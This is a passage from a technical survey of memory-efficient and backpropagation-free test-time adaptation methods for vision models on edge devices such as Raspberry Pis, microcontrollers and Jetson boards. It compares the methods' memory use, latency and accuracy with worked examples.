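In the forward pass, the example convolution multiplies each of its 36,864 weights by an input at 3,136 positions in each of 64 images, which takes about 7.4 billion multiplications (ignoring edge effects). The backward pass does two calculations of this size, one for the weight gradient and one for the input gradient, so it takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. A full update includes both passes, so it takes about three times the arithmetic of a prediction. A frozen convolution skips the weight gradient, so its backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as its forward pass.

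Timings on a desktop graphics card are close to these ratios. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed several methods on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images. Prediction alone took 38.7 milliseconds. SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT that updates the whole feature extractor without pseudo-labels, took another 79.8 milliseconds for each update, 2.1 times as long as prediction.

Tent's backward pass took 56.1 milliseconds, 1.4 times as long as its 38.7-millisecond forward pass, although most of its weights are frozen. Normalisation layers do little arithmetic but read and write large tensors, which may explain why the ratio exceeds 1. SAR computes a second gradient, so it needs two backward passes and an extra forward pass. Based on Tent's times, these three passes should take 56.1 + 38.7 + 56.1 = 150.9 milliseconds, and they took 154.1.

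Moving the saved activations also takes energy. They rarely fit in the small memory on the processor chip, so the device writes them to main memory in the forward pass and reads them back in the backward pass. According to Cai and colleagues, reading from main memory uses about 100 times as much energy as reading from the on-chip memory.

### Quantised models and inference-only chips

Small devices often run quantised models, which store each weight as a small integer instead of a 32-bit number. If 8-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so an update of 0.0005 is rounded away and repeating it never changes the weight. A 32-bit copy of the weights would preserve these small changes, but it would take four times as much memory as the 8-bit weights. *LeanTTA* (2025) lists the instability of fine-tuning quantised models as an obstacle to backpropagation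 on small devices, along with limited memory and the need for large batches.

Developers also tend to merge each normalisation layer into the convolution before it, because

γ(xW − μ)/σ + β = x(γW/σ) + (β − γμ/σ).

The right-hand side is a single layer with new weights and a new offset, which gives the same predictions in less time. But it no longer has the separate γ and β that Tent updates, or the stored μ and σ that the device could otherwise replace. Jia and colleagues report that models for microcontrollers usually have merged layers, and they found no microcontroller library that supported separate normalisation.

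The software may lack a backward pass. Jia and colleagues started from TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for running models on microcontrollers, and had to write the backward calculations for its convolutions, pooling and other layers. Similarly, if a chip that accelerates only inference cannot run the operations that gradients need, a slower general-purpose processor has to run them.

### Measurements on small devices

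Tent updates only the normalisation layers, but it still ran out of memory on both devices that Jia and colleagues ran it on. One was a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W with 512 megabytes of memory, running a ResNet-50, and the other was a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes, running the much smaller MCUNet.

Smaller batches use less memory but give worse normalisation statistics. With a batch size of one, the best of the earlier methods that Jia and colleagues tested on MCUNet scored 13.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 60.2% without adaptation. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation via Decoupled BN Update For Edge Devices* proposes using large batches to compute the mean and standard deviation, which needs no backward pass, and small batches to update γ and β.

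TinyTTA avoids a backward pass through most of the network. The developer divides the model into a few blocks and attaches a small classifier, or exit, to each. If an exit's prediction for an image has low entropy, the model returns that prediction and skips the remaining blocks. Only the exits are updated on the device, so it doesn't need to save activations for a backward pass through the frozen blocks. The exits normalise their weights instead of their features, so they don't depend on batch size.

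On the microcontroller, adaptation raised MCUNet's accuracy from 60.2% to 64.3% and its working memory from 82.8 to 123 kilobytes. The average time per image fell from 55.8 to 50.7 milliseconds because some images exited the network early. The developer must train the blocks and exits on source data before deployment, so the method cannot adapt an existing model without this training.

Larger models and batches need far more memory. *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation on ImageNet-C with batches of 64. A ResNet-50 used 817 megabytes of memory without adaptation and 5,901 with Tent. CMF, SPA and LAW, three newer methods that also process altered copies of the images, each used 10.4 to 11.7 gigabytes on the networks tested.

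Ma and colleagues then tried a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor and about 3.5 gigabytes free for the model. Tent, SAR, CMF and SPA all ran out of memory. Of the methods with a backward pass, only L-TTA fitted, using 3,249 megabytes.

### Why BoTTA's peaks were so low

In Ma and colleagues' test, Tent used 7.2 times as much memory as the unadapted ResNet-50. Danilowski and colleagues measured a much lower ratio, 1.08, for SHOT in BoTTA, using a Raspberry Pi 4B with 8 gigabytes of memory. Even T3A, which has no backward pass, reached 1.05 on that device.

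The two tests must have involved quite different work. The Pi could hold at most 8 gigabytes, so an 8% increase in peak memory is at most about 0.6 gigabytes. Tent added 5.1 gigabytes in Ma and colleagues' test, and SHOT updates more of the network than Tent does. Danilowski and colleagues do not name the model they profiled, but three differences could account for the gap.

**Batch size.** Danilowski and colleagues say they used batches of 64 throughout, although a smaller batch would explain the low peak. Tent's extra 5.1 gigabytes come to about 79 megabytes per image, so 0.6 gigabytes would be enough for seven or eight images.

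Smaller images and a smaller model are a more likely explanation. A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels, 1/49 as many as the 224-by-224 images that networks usually take from ImageNet. If every feature map shrank in proportion, Tent's extra memory would fall from 5.1 gigabytes to about 104 megabytes. The ResNet-26 in BoTTA's accuracy tests is also smaller than ResNet-50.

Fixed software overhead can make the relative increase in memory look small. The programming language, the machine-learning library and the loaded data take up memory whether or not the model adapts, and an extra 104 megabytes is only 8% of a program that already occupies 1.3 gigabytes. The result for T3A supports this explanation, since SHOT's peak memory exceeded T3A's by only 3% of the unadapted peak, even though SHOT runs a backward pass and T3A does not.

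Jia and colleagues' figures for the Pi Zero leave out this overhead because they were calculated for the model's own memory alone, so their ratios and BoTTA's measure different things. BoTTA's ratio of 1.08 doesn't show that a backward pass would fit on a smaller device. To determine that, a developer needs the absolute peak memory for the actual model, batch size and software.

### Counting the time that adaptation takes

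A standard benchmark waits for each update to finish before it supplies the next batch, but a camera keeps producing frames while the model updates. Alfarra and colleagues (2024) proposed a test in which batches arrive as fast as the unadapted model can process them. As Sreeram and colleagues describe it, a method that takes three times as long as plain inference adapts to one batch in three, and an unadapted or earlier version of the model predicts the other two. In this test, fast, simple methods outperformed slower ones that had been more accurate without a time limit.

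Sreeram and colleagues object that a small device may not have room for a second model. They also criticise the test for rounding delays up. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, methods that take 101 and 199 milliseconds both lose half the batches.

Their own test, Tempora, has no second model, and missed batches count as wrong. It holds the newest batch in memory until the model is free, so a slight delay costs little. When batches arrive at the speed of plain inference, the score is

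share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches.

On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and a desktop graphics card, Tent processed 41.2% of the batches with 40.3% accuracy, for a score of 16.6%. The unadapted model scored 18.2%, and recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics scored 30.8%. Without a time limit, CMF had the highest average accuracy, 49.1%, but it scored only 11.5% with the limit.

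The delay was larger on a Raspberry Pi 5. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. The adaptation times are multiples of the time for a plain prediction and don't include it.

| Method | Adaptation time, Pi 5 | Adaptation time, graphics card | Accuracy without a time limit | Timed score, Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 0 | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Recomputed batch normalisation | 0 | 0 | 77.2% | 77.2% |
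| Tent | 2.7 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 24.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 6.0 | 2.2 | 65.4% | 12.0% |
| SAR | 6.1 | 3.4 | 78.2% | 12.0% |

The graphics-card times are again close to the arithmetic estimates, but the Pi times are well above them. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and to less optimised software for backward passes on ordinary processors. Even without a time limit, Tent gained only 2.5 percentage points over recomputing the statistics, which is little for an update that takes 2.7 times as long as a prediction.

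These scores assume that data never stop arriving. When the Pi had four times as long for each batch, Tent returned to 79.7%, while SAR still reached only 47.0%. Occasional updates could also run while the device is idle, as Danilowski and colleagues recommend. For applications with a user waiting, Tempora has another score, which gives less credit for a correct answer the longer it takes. Tent makes its prediction before it updates, so the backward pass mainly delays the answer to the next request. Even updating only the last layer may take too long for systems with tight deadlines. It added 209 milliseconds in the case study *Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks at the Edge*.

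Tempora's third test gives each method a fixed amount of extra time, after which the model freezes. With about 12 seconds on the Pi, Tent adapted to 6.4% of the batches and then scored 10.6% on the rest, close to random guessing. SHOT-IM adapted to only 3.2% but scored 70.2% afterwards. The difference comes mostly from the normalisation statistics. Tent's implementation discards the source values and had processed too few batches to estimate new ones, while SHOT-IM keeps the source values as a starting point. In a similar test on ImageNet-C, Sreeram and colleagues found that other methods also did much better if they kept the source statistics. A device that adapts briefly and then freezes should therefore keep the source statistics.

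## Backpropagation with less stored memory

A device can use less memory for saved activations by recomputing them, storing them with fewer bits, or processing fewer images at once. Other methods change which parameters the device trains so that computing the gradients requires much smaller inputs.

### Recomputing activations

Gradient checkpointing saves activations at a few points in the network and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In a network of 100 equal layers, an ordinary full update stores 100 layers' worth of activations. With checkpointing, the device saves only the input to every tenth layer, or 10 layers' worth. The backward pass then works through the network ten layers at a time, starting with the last ten. For each group, the device reruns the layers from their saved input, keeps all their activations, computes the gradients and discards the activations. It therefore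 holds at most about 20 layers' worth at once.

For n equal layers in k segments, the memory is about

k + n/k,

which is smallest when k = √n. With 5 or 20 segments instead of 10, the example would need 25 units. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, used this method to cut the memory for training a 1,000-layer image network from 48 gigabytes to 7.

Checkpointing adds roughly one forward pass to each update. A full update normally takes about three times the arithmetic of a prediction, so checkpointing raises this to about four times, an increase of a third. The gradients are the same, so accuracy does not change. One variant adds less computation by storing the outputs of the convolutions and recomputing only the normalisation layers and activation functions, which need little arithmetic.

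Checkpointing saves less when most of the network is frozen, because the device has already dropped many activations. Hong, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MECTA* by applying checkpointing to Tent on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. It reduced saved activations from 2,845 to 1,618 megabytes and increased the arithmetic per image by about a quarter.

### Storing fewer bits

Compression keeps every activation but stores it less precisely. *ActNN* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses an average of 2 bits per number. The forward pass still runs at full precision, so the predictions are unaffected, and only the backward pass uses the compressed copy.

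Two bits can represent four levels. If a group of activations runs from 0 to 1, the levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An activation of 0.4 lies a fifth of the way from 0.33 to 0.67, so ActNN stores it as 0.33 with probability 0.8 and as 0.67 with probability 0.2. The average stored value is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.4. In a linear layer, the weight gradient is proportional to the saved input, so the gradient is also correct on average. Rounding to the nearest level would store 0.33 every time, and the error would not average out.

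Storing a minimum and range for each group of 256 numbers adds 0.125 bits per number. With this overhead included, the saved input of the example convolution shrinks from 51.4 to 3.4 megabytes. Across whole networks, Chen and colleagues measured a 12-fold reduction in activation memory, with an accuracy loss below 0.5% on classification, detection and segmentation.

ActNN's random rounding makes individual gradients noisier, which leaves the parameters further from the best solution when the learning rate is fixed. ActNN therefore gives more bits to the layers and images where rounding would add the most noise. Its tests used long training runs on labeled data, in which rounding errors can average out over many updates. The errors have less chance to average out on a device that takes a single step on each batch.

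### One input at a time

Gradient accumulation splits a batch into smaller pieces. For a batch of eight images, the device can run the forward and backward passes on one image at a time, adding each gradient to a running total and discarding the activations before starting the next. It then makes one update with the average gradient. The result is the same as processing all eight images together, but the device never holds more than one image's activations. The amount of arithmetic is also the same, though it may take longer because the processor can do less of it in parallel.

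This works only if the images do not affect one another's outputs, which is not the case when batch normalisation computes its statistics from the current batch. The loss must also be a sum over images. Entropy is such a sum, but SHOT's diversity term depends on the average prediction, so the device would first need a forward pass over the whole batch to compute it.

In *BioTrain*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) used gradient accumulation to run full backpropagation on GAP9, a microcontroller with 1.5 megabytes of main on-chip memory. They adapted two small networks for wearable sensors. One has 7,900 parameters and detects tongue movements from the brain's electrical signals (EEG), and the other has 4,100 parameters and recognises eye movements (EOG). They trained both on labelled recordings from a calibration session.

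A full update with ordinary batch normalisation and batches of 8 would need 5.36 megabytes of memory for the EEG network and 2.24 for the EOG network. BioTrain reduces these to 0.67 and 0.28 megabytes. Both are eightfold reductions, which matches the batch size, so gradient accumulation accounts for all of the savings. Wang and colleagues made accumulation possible by replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation before training the networks.

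The microcontroller's processor cores work from only 128 kilobytes of fast memory, which is too little for some of the long recordings, so BioTrain's compiler divides each calculation into short stretches of recording time. A convolution's weight gradient is a sum over time steps, so the software can compute it one stretch at a time and add the results. The compiler also decides in advance where every array will go in memory.

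The table gives average accuracy after calibration for a new user.

| Signal | No adaptation | Last layer only | Full update, batch normalisation | BioTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 50.8% | 74.8% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| EOG | 78.1% | 83.3% | 88.7% | 87.7% |

BioTrain's lead over the ordinary full update on EEG probably comes from group normalisation, because gradient accumulation alone does not improve a gradient. Each dataset has only five people, and accuracy varied by about 8 to 11 percentage points around BioTrain's averages. BioTrain's gain over updating only the last layer is large for EEG and modest for EOG.

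On the EEG network, full backpropagation on a batch of 8 took 470 milliseconds and used 20 millijoules. Updating only the last layer still took 360 milliseconds, although it needed only a third of the arithmetic. With full backpropagation, a calibration session of 40 passes over 200 recordings would last about eight minutes, and a 320 mAh battery could power 211 sessions. Full backpropagation can fit in under a megabyte of memory, but these networks are thousands of times smaller than a ResNet-50.

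### MECTA, EcoTTA and SURGEON

Tent saves normalised features whose total size is the sum over layers of batch size × channels × height × width. MECTA replaces each batch-normalisation layer with a version that reduces this total in three ways.

**Batch.** MECTA uses smaller batches and steadies the statistics with a running average. The weight of each new batch is

r = 1 − e^(−D),

where D measures how far the batch's mean and variance lie from the running values. If every channel has standard deviation 1 and its mean moves by 0.1, r is about 0.01 and the average hardly changes. If the means move by 1, r is 0.63 and the layer quickly replaces the old statistics.

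At each step, MECTA picks a random subset of the channels and does not save their features, so the scale γ of those channels receives no gradient in that step. Because the subset changes every time, the γ of every channel is eventually updated. Predictions always use the full network.

When a layer's r falls below a threshold, the data reaching it have stopped shifting, and MECTA stores no activations for it. This lowers average memory more than peak memory. Many layers need training again just after a shift, so the device must still have enough memory to store their activations at the same time.

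Hong and colleagues combined MECTA with EATA, a variant of Tent that skips unreliable images and limits changes to important parameters. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, adding MECTA reduced saved features from 2,845 to 847 megabytes but lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.9%. MECTA improved accuracy when memory was fixed. With a limit of about 411 megabytes and a more robust ResNet-50, EATA alone could use batches of only 8 and scored 41.4%. Checkpointing allowed batches of 16 and raised accuracy to 51.4%, while MECTA allowed batches of 30 and raised it to 56.7%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without a backward pass scored 48.5% with batches of 128.

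*EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) freezes the original network, divides it into four or five parts and attaches a small side network to each. Each side network has one batch-normalisation layer and a convolution block. The device saves full inputs only for the side networks, but the backward path is not much shorter because the gradient still has to cross the frozen layers between them.

On ImageNet-C with a robustly trained ResNet-50, EcoTTA used 438 megabytes with four side networks and had an error of 55.2%. With five side networks, it used 747 megabytes and had an error of 54.4%. Tent used 1,486 megabytes and had an error of 56.1%. The memory totals cover parameters and saved activations. In a test on CIFAR-100-C, EcoTTA took 4 minutes 41 seconds and Tent took 4 minutes 2 seconds.

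The developer must train the side networks on labelled source data before deployment, though a small sample may be enough. With 2,500 source images, a smaller network's error on CIFAR-100-C was 37.2%, compared with 36.3% with the full training set. EcoTTA does not solve the problem of small batches. On single images, its error was 99.0%. Mixing source and target statistics lowered the error to 51.8%, but the same mixing without training gave 54.0%.

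Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SURGEON*, keep the original network and can update all of it, but save only part of each layer's input. The method zeroes a share of the activations and stores the rest, with one bit per position to record where they were. It sets that share separately for each layer, using two measurements:

- G, the root-mean-square size of the layer's weight gradients, which indicates how much the layer has to learn from the current batch.
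- M = −log(the layer's share of all saved activations), which is higher for layers that take little memory.

SURGEON divides each measurement by its largest value across the layers and multiplies the two to get an importance I. The share it removes is

1 − I / (largest I of any layer).

Suppose three layers hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the saved activations, and the first has gradients twice as large as the others'. Their importances are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.50, so SURGEON removes 56%, 48% and 0% of their activations. The first layer loses the most despite its large gradients because it takes so much space. In total, the device keeps about 52% of the activations.

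Finding G requires an extra backward pass before the one that updates the model. SURGEON can limit the memory this extra pass uses by running it on one randomly chosen image from the batch or by removing 90% of the activations in every layer. At equal memory, varying the share of activations removed from each layer gave higher accuracy than removing the same share from every layer.

The table shows Ma and colleagues' measurements on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer with a graphics processor, for CIFAR-100-C with batches of 8. The memory figures include only cached activations.

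| Method | Error | Activation memory | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed batch normalisation | 44.0% | 8.0 MB | 25 ms |
| Tent | 41.9% | 109.0 MB | 66 ms |
| Gradient checkpointing | 45.2% | 62.1 MB | 118 ms |
| EcoTTA | 39.6% | 42.0 MB | 80 ms |
| MECTA | 38.2% | 22.8 MB | 67 ms |
| SURGEON, all layers | 37.8% | 22.4 MB | 117 ms |
| SURGEON, normalisation layers only | 37.9% | 19.9 MB | 79 ms |

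Checkpointing leaves the gradients unchanged, so its high error must come from the update it was combined with. SURGEON and MECTA were almost equal in memory and accuracy here, and MECTA was faster. However, MECTA was much less reliable in the same paper's ImageNet-C test, which presented the corruptions in ten different orders. Its error varied widely between orders and averaged 70.1%, compared with 55.5% for SURGEON and 60.5% for recomputed statistics.

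SURGEON also works on networks without batch normalisation. Segformer-B5, a transformer that labels every pixel of an image, has only one batch normalisation layer. On driving scenes in bad weather and at night, SURGEON lowered the model's error from 43.3% to 42.2%, while MECTA raised it to 47.2%.

### MemFLoRA

Low-rank adapters have few trainable parameters, but in convolutional networks they may not reduce memory use. Akbulut and colleagues tested LoRA-C, which trains both matrices of each adapter, on a network called T-ResNet. LoRA-C reduced the number of trained parameters from 560,900 to 12,800, but it stored 57.4 megabytes of activations, slightly more than the 56.7 megabytes stored for a full update.

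The gradients of an adapter explain why. Let x be a layer's input with C channels. The down-projection P reduces it to R channels, where R is the rank, and the up-projection U expands the result to the layer's output width:

q = Px, adapter output = Uq.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output, then

gradient for U = g qᵀ,

gradient for P = (Uᵀg) xᵀ.

Training P requires storing x, which has C channels, while training U requires storing only q, which has R. MemFLoRA therefore fixes P at random values and trains only U. The gradient can still pass through the adapter to earlier layers because that step uses P and U but not x.

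The rest of the layer must also avoid saving full-width inputs. Its convolution is frozen, so it doesn't need to save its input. MemFLoRA calibrates the normalisation statistics on one batch of target data and then fixes them. Normalisation then only multiplies each channel by a constant a = γ/σ and adds another constant, so it doesn't need to save its input either. MemFLoRA runs convolution, normalisation and ReLU as one custom operation, which stores a one-bit mask for ReLU instead of a full array.

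In the 64-channel example convolution, a rank-2 adapter would store q and the ReLU mask, which take 1.6 megabytes each. A full update would store the inputs of the convolution and the normalisation layer, which take about 103 megabytes together.

The layer's output becomes

ReLU(normalised convolution output + a × Uq).

Without the factor a, the normalised output and the adapter would have very different scales. In one test, a rank-2 adapter scored 0.76 with the factor and 0.20 without it. U starts at zero, as in ordinary LoRA. It contains the convolution's spatial filter, so it can learn new patterns over time as well as new mixtures of channels.

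Akbulut and colleagues tested MemFLoRA on three datasets of people's activities recorded by body-worn sensors. They gave each model 50 steps of supervised fine-tuning with batches of 64. The table gives macro-F1 for rank-4 adapters, averaged over 20 runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and shift | Network | No adaptation | Full update | MemFLoRA |
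|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, new person | MobileNetV2 | 0.585 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Opportunity, new person | T-ResNet | 0.511 | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| RealWorld, new body location | MobileNetV2 | 0.610 | 0.911 | 0.886 |
| RealWorld, new body location | T-ResNet | 0.449 | 0.903 | 0.859 |
| RealDisp, new sensor placement | MobileNetV2 | 0.791 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| RealDisp, new sensor placement | T-ResNet | 0.526 | 0.891 | 0.787 |

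MemFLoRA averaged 0.827 over ranks 2, 4 and 8, compared with 0.798 for LoRA-C and about 0.88 for full fine-tuning. It recovers most of the gain from full fine-tuning, but scores more than 0.1 lower than full fine-tuning on RealDisp with T-ResNet.

At rank 2, MemFLoRA used 98.5% less memory for stored activations than full fine-tuning on T-ResNet and 98.7% less on MobileNetV2. Peak training memory, which also includes weights and optimiser state, was 94.9% and 97.3% lower, respectively. The savings are smaller with a batch size of one because activations take up a smaller share of memory. In that case, the peak on T-ResNet fell from 9.0 to 2.4 megabytes, a 73% reduction. MemFLoRA needs about 70% of the arithmetic of a full update.

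On a Jetson Orin Nano, total memory for adapting MobileNetV2 peaked at 95 megabytes instead of 673. Temporary buffers in the first few layers took up 83 of those 95 megabytes.

The MemFLoRA-SG variant also trains P. It runs the network forward a second time and uses each x as soon as it reappears, so it never has to store them all. This raised the average score to 0.839 but took slightly more arithmetic than a full update. Neither version has Tent's small-batch problem, because the normalisation statistics are fixed. But all these results come from labelled data, and entropy-based updates could be less stable.

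### Equal memory on a Jetson

Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025), in *EmbodiTTA*, measured several of these methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, alongside one of their own. EmbodiTTA watches a running average of prediction entropy and adapts only when this rises well above its level after the last adaptation. It then works in three steps:

1. It compares the new images with a pool of stored normalisation settings and starts from the closest match. Each set takes 480 kilobytes for a ResNet-50.
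2. It updates the mean and standard deviation over several hundred stored images, using forward passes alone.
3. It updates γ and β with a backward pass on small batches, which can be single images.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C and peak memory for a ResNet-50. SAR used a version with group normalisation.

| Method | Accuracy, batch of 1 | Memory, batch of 1 | Accuracy, batch of 16 | Memory, batch of 16 |
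|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.9% | 242 MB | 26.9% | 358 MB |
| SAR | 35.1% | 429 MB | 35.2% | 1,723 MB |
| MECTA | 12.0% | 378 MB | 33.2% | 1,231 MB |
| SURGEON | 0.4% | 454 MB | 10.0% | 1,750 MB |
| EmbodiTTA | 33.8% | 414 MB | 37.4% | 1,632 MB |

With less than 500 megabytes of memory, only SAR and EmbodiTTA improved on the unadapted model. SAR was slightly ahead on ImageNet-C, but EmbodiTTA led 78.0% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C. MECTA needed 1,231 megabytes to approach the accuracy that EmbodiTTA reached with 414.

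The methods in this comparison differ in more than how they save memory. SURGEON's failure on single images probably comes from the normalisation statistics, since its own Jetson test mixed in source statistics and used batches of 8. EmbodiTTA also benefits from starting at the closest stored settings, which gave 34.6% accuracy in a separate single-image test, compared with 27.8% when each adaptation continued from the last one.

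Peak memory falls by a smaller percentage than the memory used for saved activations, because it also includes weights and temporary buffers. With batches of 64 on a server, MECTA's peak memory was 3,836 megabytes, 38% less than the 6,228 megabytes used by a later version of EATA. The 70% reduction reported by Hong and colleagues counted only saved activations.

EmbodiTTA is also faster over long streams because it usually skips the backward pass. It processed 10,000 CIFAR images one at a time in 239 seconds, compared with 770 for SURGEON and 1,600 for MECTA. However, it reacts late, because it took an average of 459 images to detect a shift and then had to collect at least 128 more before adapting. On ImageNet-C it collected 512, which take up about 77 megabytes uncompressed. With the other two components switched off, adapting only after a detected shift scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly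 below the 78.2% for continual updates, and used 1,660 images for adaptation instead of 150,000.

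## Adapting without backpropagation

MECTA, SURGEON and MemFLoRA store fewer activations, but they still need a backward pass, which many quantised models and inference-only chips cannot run. A device can adapt without one by correcting features or outputs with a fixed formula, or by trying small changes to the model and comparing the results. Both methods need little more memory than prediction does. Their running time varies far more, from one forward pass per batch for some formulas to 28 for some methods that try changes.

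### Correcting statistics, prototypes and outputs

The correction that uses the fewest computing resources for a convolutional network is to replace the stored mean and standard deviation in its batch-normalisation layers. *Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging* (Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares this with T3A, which adjusts only the classifier. The table gives average error.

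| Network and dataset | No adaptation | Replaced statistics | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 20.3% | 38.9% |
| ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100-C | 46.4% | 35.5% | 45.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 82.0% | 68.6% | 84.1% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-C | 60.2% | 60.2% | 60.6% |

The transformer has no batch normalisation, so there was nothing to replace.

An ordinary classifier scores each class by the dot product of the image's features with that class's weights. T3A treats those weights as a prototype, an example of what the class looks like, and averages them with the features of test images that the model confidently assigned to the class. Suppose the prototype for dogs is (1, 0), and the model confidently labels two foggy images as dogs, both with features (0.8, 0.6). The new prototype is (0.87, 0.4). A third foggy dog image with features (0.6, 0.8) then scores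 0.84 for "dog" instead of 0.6.

T3A can adjust when a class's features shift, but it can't separate classes whose features have merged. In *ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it raised a vision transformer's accuracy on sketches from 44.9% to 47.6%. But *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) reports that T3A lowered average accuracy from 55.5% to 54.1% across two transformers and three datasets.

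LAME leaves the whole network unchanged and adjusts the output probabilities so that images with similar features get similar labels. It multiplies each image's probability for a class by exp(s), where s is the similarity-weighted sum of its neighbours' probabilities for that class, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It repeats this until the probabilities converge. If an image has probabilities (0.45, 0.55) and its one neighbour, with weight 1, has (0.9, 0.1), the first step changes the image's probabilities to (0.65, 0.35), which switches its label from the second class to the first.

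This helps only if neighbours usually belong to the same class. A shuffled batch of 64 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains about two same-class pairs on average. This may explain why LAME averaged only 54.5% in Sójka and colleagues' tests. LAME should do better when a camera films one scene at a time.

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2026) re-centres the features just before the classifier. If a shift adds the same vector to every image's features, it adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which can favour a class such as "frog" on every image. NEO subtracts the average of the target features, which removes the common vector.

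NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C after adapting on one batch of 64 images. Adapting on images of a single class also improved accuracy on the other 999 classes, which fits the idea that much of the shift is common to all classes. NEO cut inference time by 63% and memory by 9% on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Orin Nano, relative to the other adaptation methods tested.

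### Aligning every block in two passes

A shift can also change how widely features spread and how they vary together. Ma and colleagues designed progressive embedding alignment (PEA) to correct these changes in every block of the network. The developer stores the source mean μ_S and covariance C_S of each block's features, which take up about 30 megabytes in total for ViT-Base. The device then passes each batch through the network twice.

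The first pass measures how far each block's mean and variances lie from the source values. PEA rescales these distances so that the least shifted block gets a strength w of 0 and the most shifted gets 1. In the second pass, it replaces the features F of each block with

(1 − w) F + w Y, where Y = (F − μ_T) C_T^(−½) C_S^(½) + μ_S.

Here μ_T and C_T are running estimates from the target data. The first matrix removes the target's correlations between features, and the second restores the source's.

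With a single feature, the matrices reduce to dividing by the target's standard deviation and multiplying by the source's. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A feature of 4 lies one standard deviation above the target mean, so full alignment moves it to (4 − 2) × ½ + 0 = 1. Half-strength alignment averages the original and aligned values, giving 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

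The running estimates matter as much as the formula. On ImageNet-C, fully aligning every block with statistics from the current batch lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.2%. Varying the alignment strength by block raised it to 52.9%, and also averaging the statistics over batches raised it to 64.5%. PEA gives each new batch a weight of 2% and restarts the average when prediction entropy jumps. A weakness of PEA is that its rescaling is relative, so it fully aligns one block even when the data have barely shifted.

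On a server, PEA used 887 megabytes of memory and took 0.31 seconds per batch of 64 images, compared with 858 megabytes and 0.18 seconds without adaptation. Tent took as long as PEA, used 6,108 megabytes and scored 58.8%. Adding two altered copies of each image raised PEA's score to 66.5% but roughly doubled its memory use and time.

PEA took 4.1 seconds to process the same batch on a Jetson Orin Nano with ViT-Base and 3.0 seconds with ResNet-50, compared with 3.5 and 0.9 seconds for prediction alone. The ViT-Base time is surprisingly low, since two passes should take about 7 seconds unless much of the 3.5 is fixed overhead. PEA fits on the device, and it still scored 61.6% on ImageNet-C with single images.

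### Correcting the inputs to a quantiser

Shifted features can also lose detail in a quantised model. If a quantiser rounds to steps of 0.1 and a channel normally runs from −2 to 2, the channel uses about 40 levels. If fog halves the channel's range, it uses about 20 levels and loses one bit of detail. Full-precision numbers would keep the same relative detail.

In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) found that a fifth of the channels they examined in a 6-bit ViT-Base lost at least half a bit in this way. Their method, QuAR, applies the one-feature formula to each channel just before the quantiser. It applies the correction at full strength before the classifier, but at half strength in the last four blocks to limit the damage from noisy estimates. At half strength, the feature of 4 becomes 2.5. The corrections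 inside the blocks use statistics from earlier batches, so one forward pass is enough.

Accuracy depends heavily on where the correction is applied. Without the part before the classifier, correcting the last four blocks raised the 6-bit model's accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%, but correcting the first four lowered it to 32.1%, because many later quantisers compounded the changes. The complete method reached 54.4% at 6 bits and raised accuracy from 28.4% to 36.0% at 3 bits.

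QuAR added 0.17 megabytes to a peak memory use of 1,601 megabytes and raised the time per image from 6.0 to 6.6 milliseconds on a desktop GPU. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it took 7% longer than plain prediction. Accuracy was almost the same with single images (54.3%) as with batches of 64. On a 6-bit ResNet-50, accuracy rose much less, from 30.1% to 31.4%.

### Evolutionary search

A formula corrects the statistics it was designed for, whereas a search can lower any loss that a forward pass can compute. FOA searches over prompts, a few extra vectors that a transformer receives alongside the image. Sójka and colleagues use the same kind of search, which works as follows for each batch:

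1. The device draws 28 candidates from a normal distribution.
2. It runs the whole batch through the model once with each candidate.
3. It scores each run by adding the prediction entropy to a weighted distance between the batch's feature statistics and stored source statistics.
4. It moves the distribution towards the best candidates and reshapes it to favour the directions in which they lay.
5. It returns the predictions from the best run.

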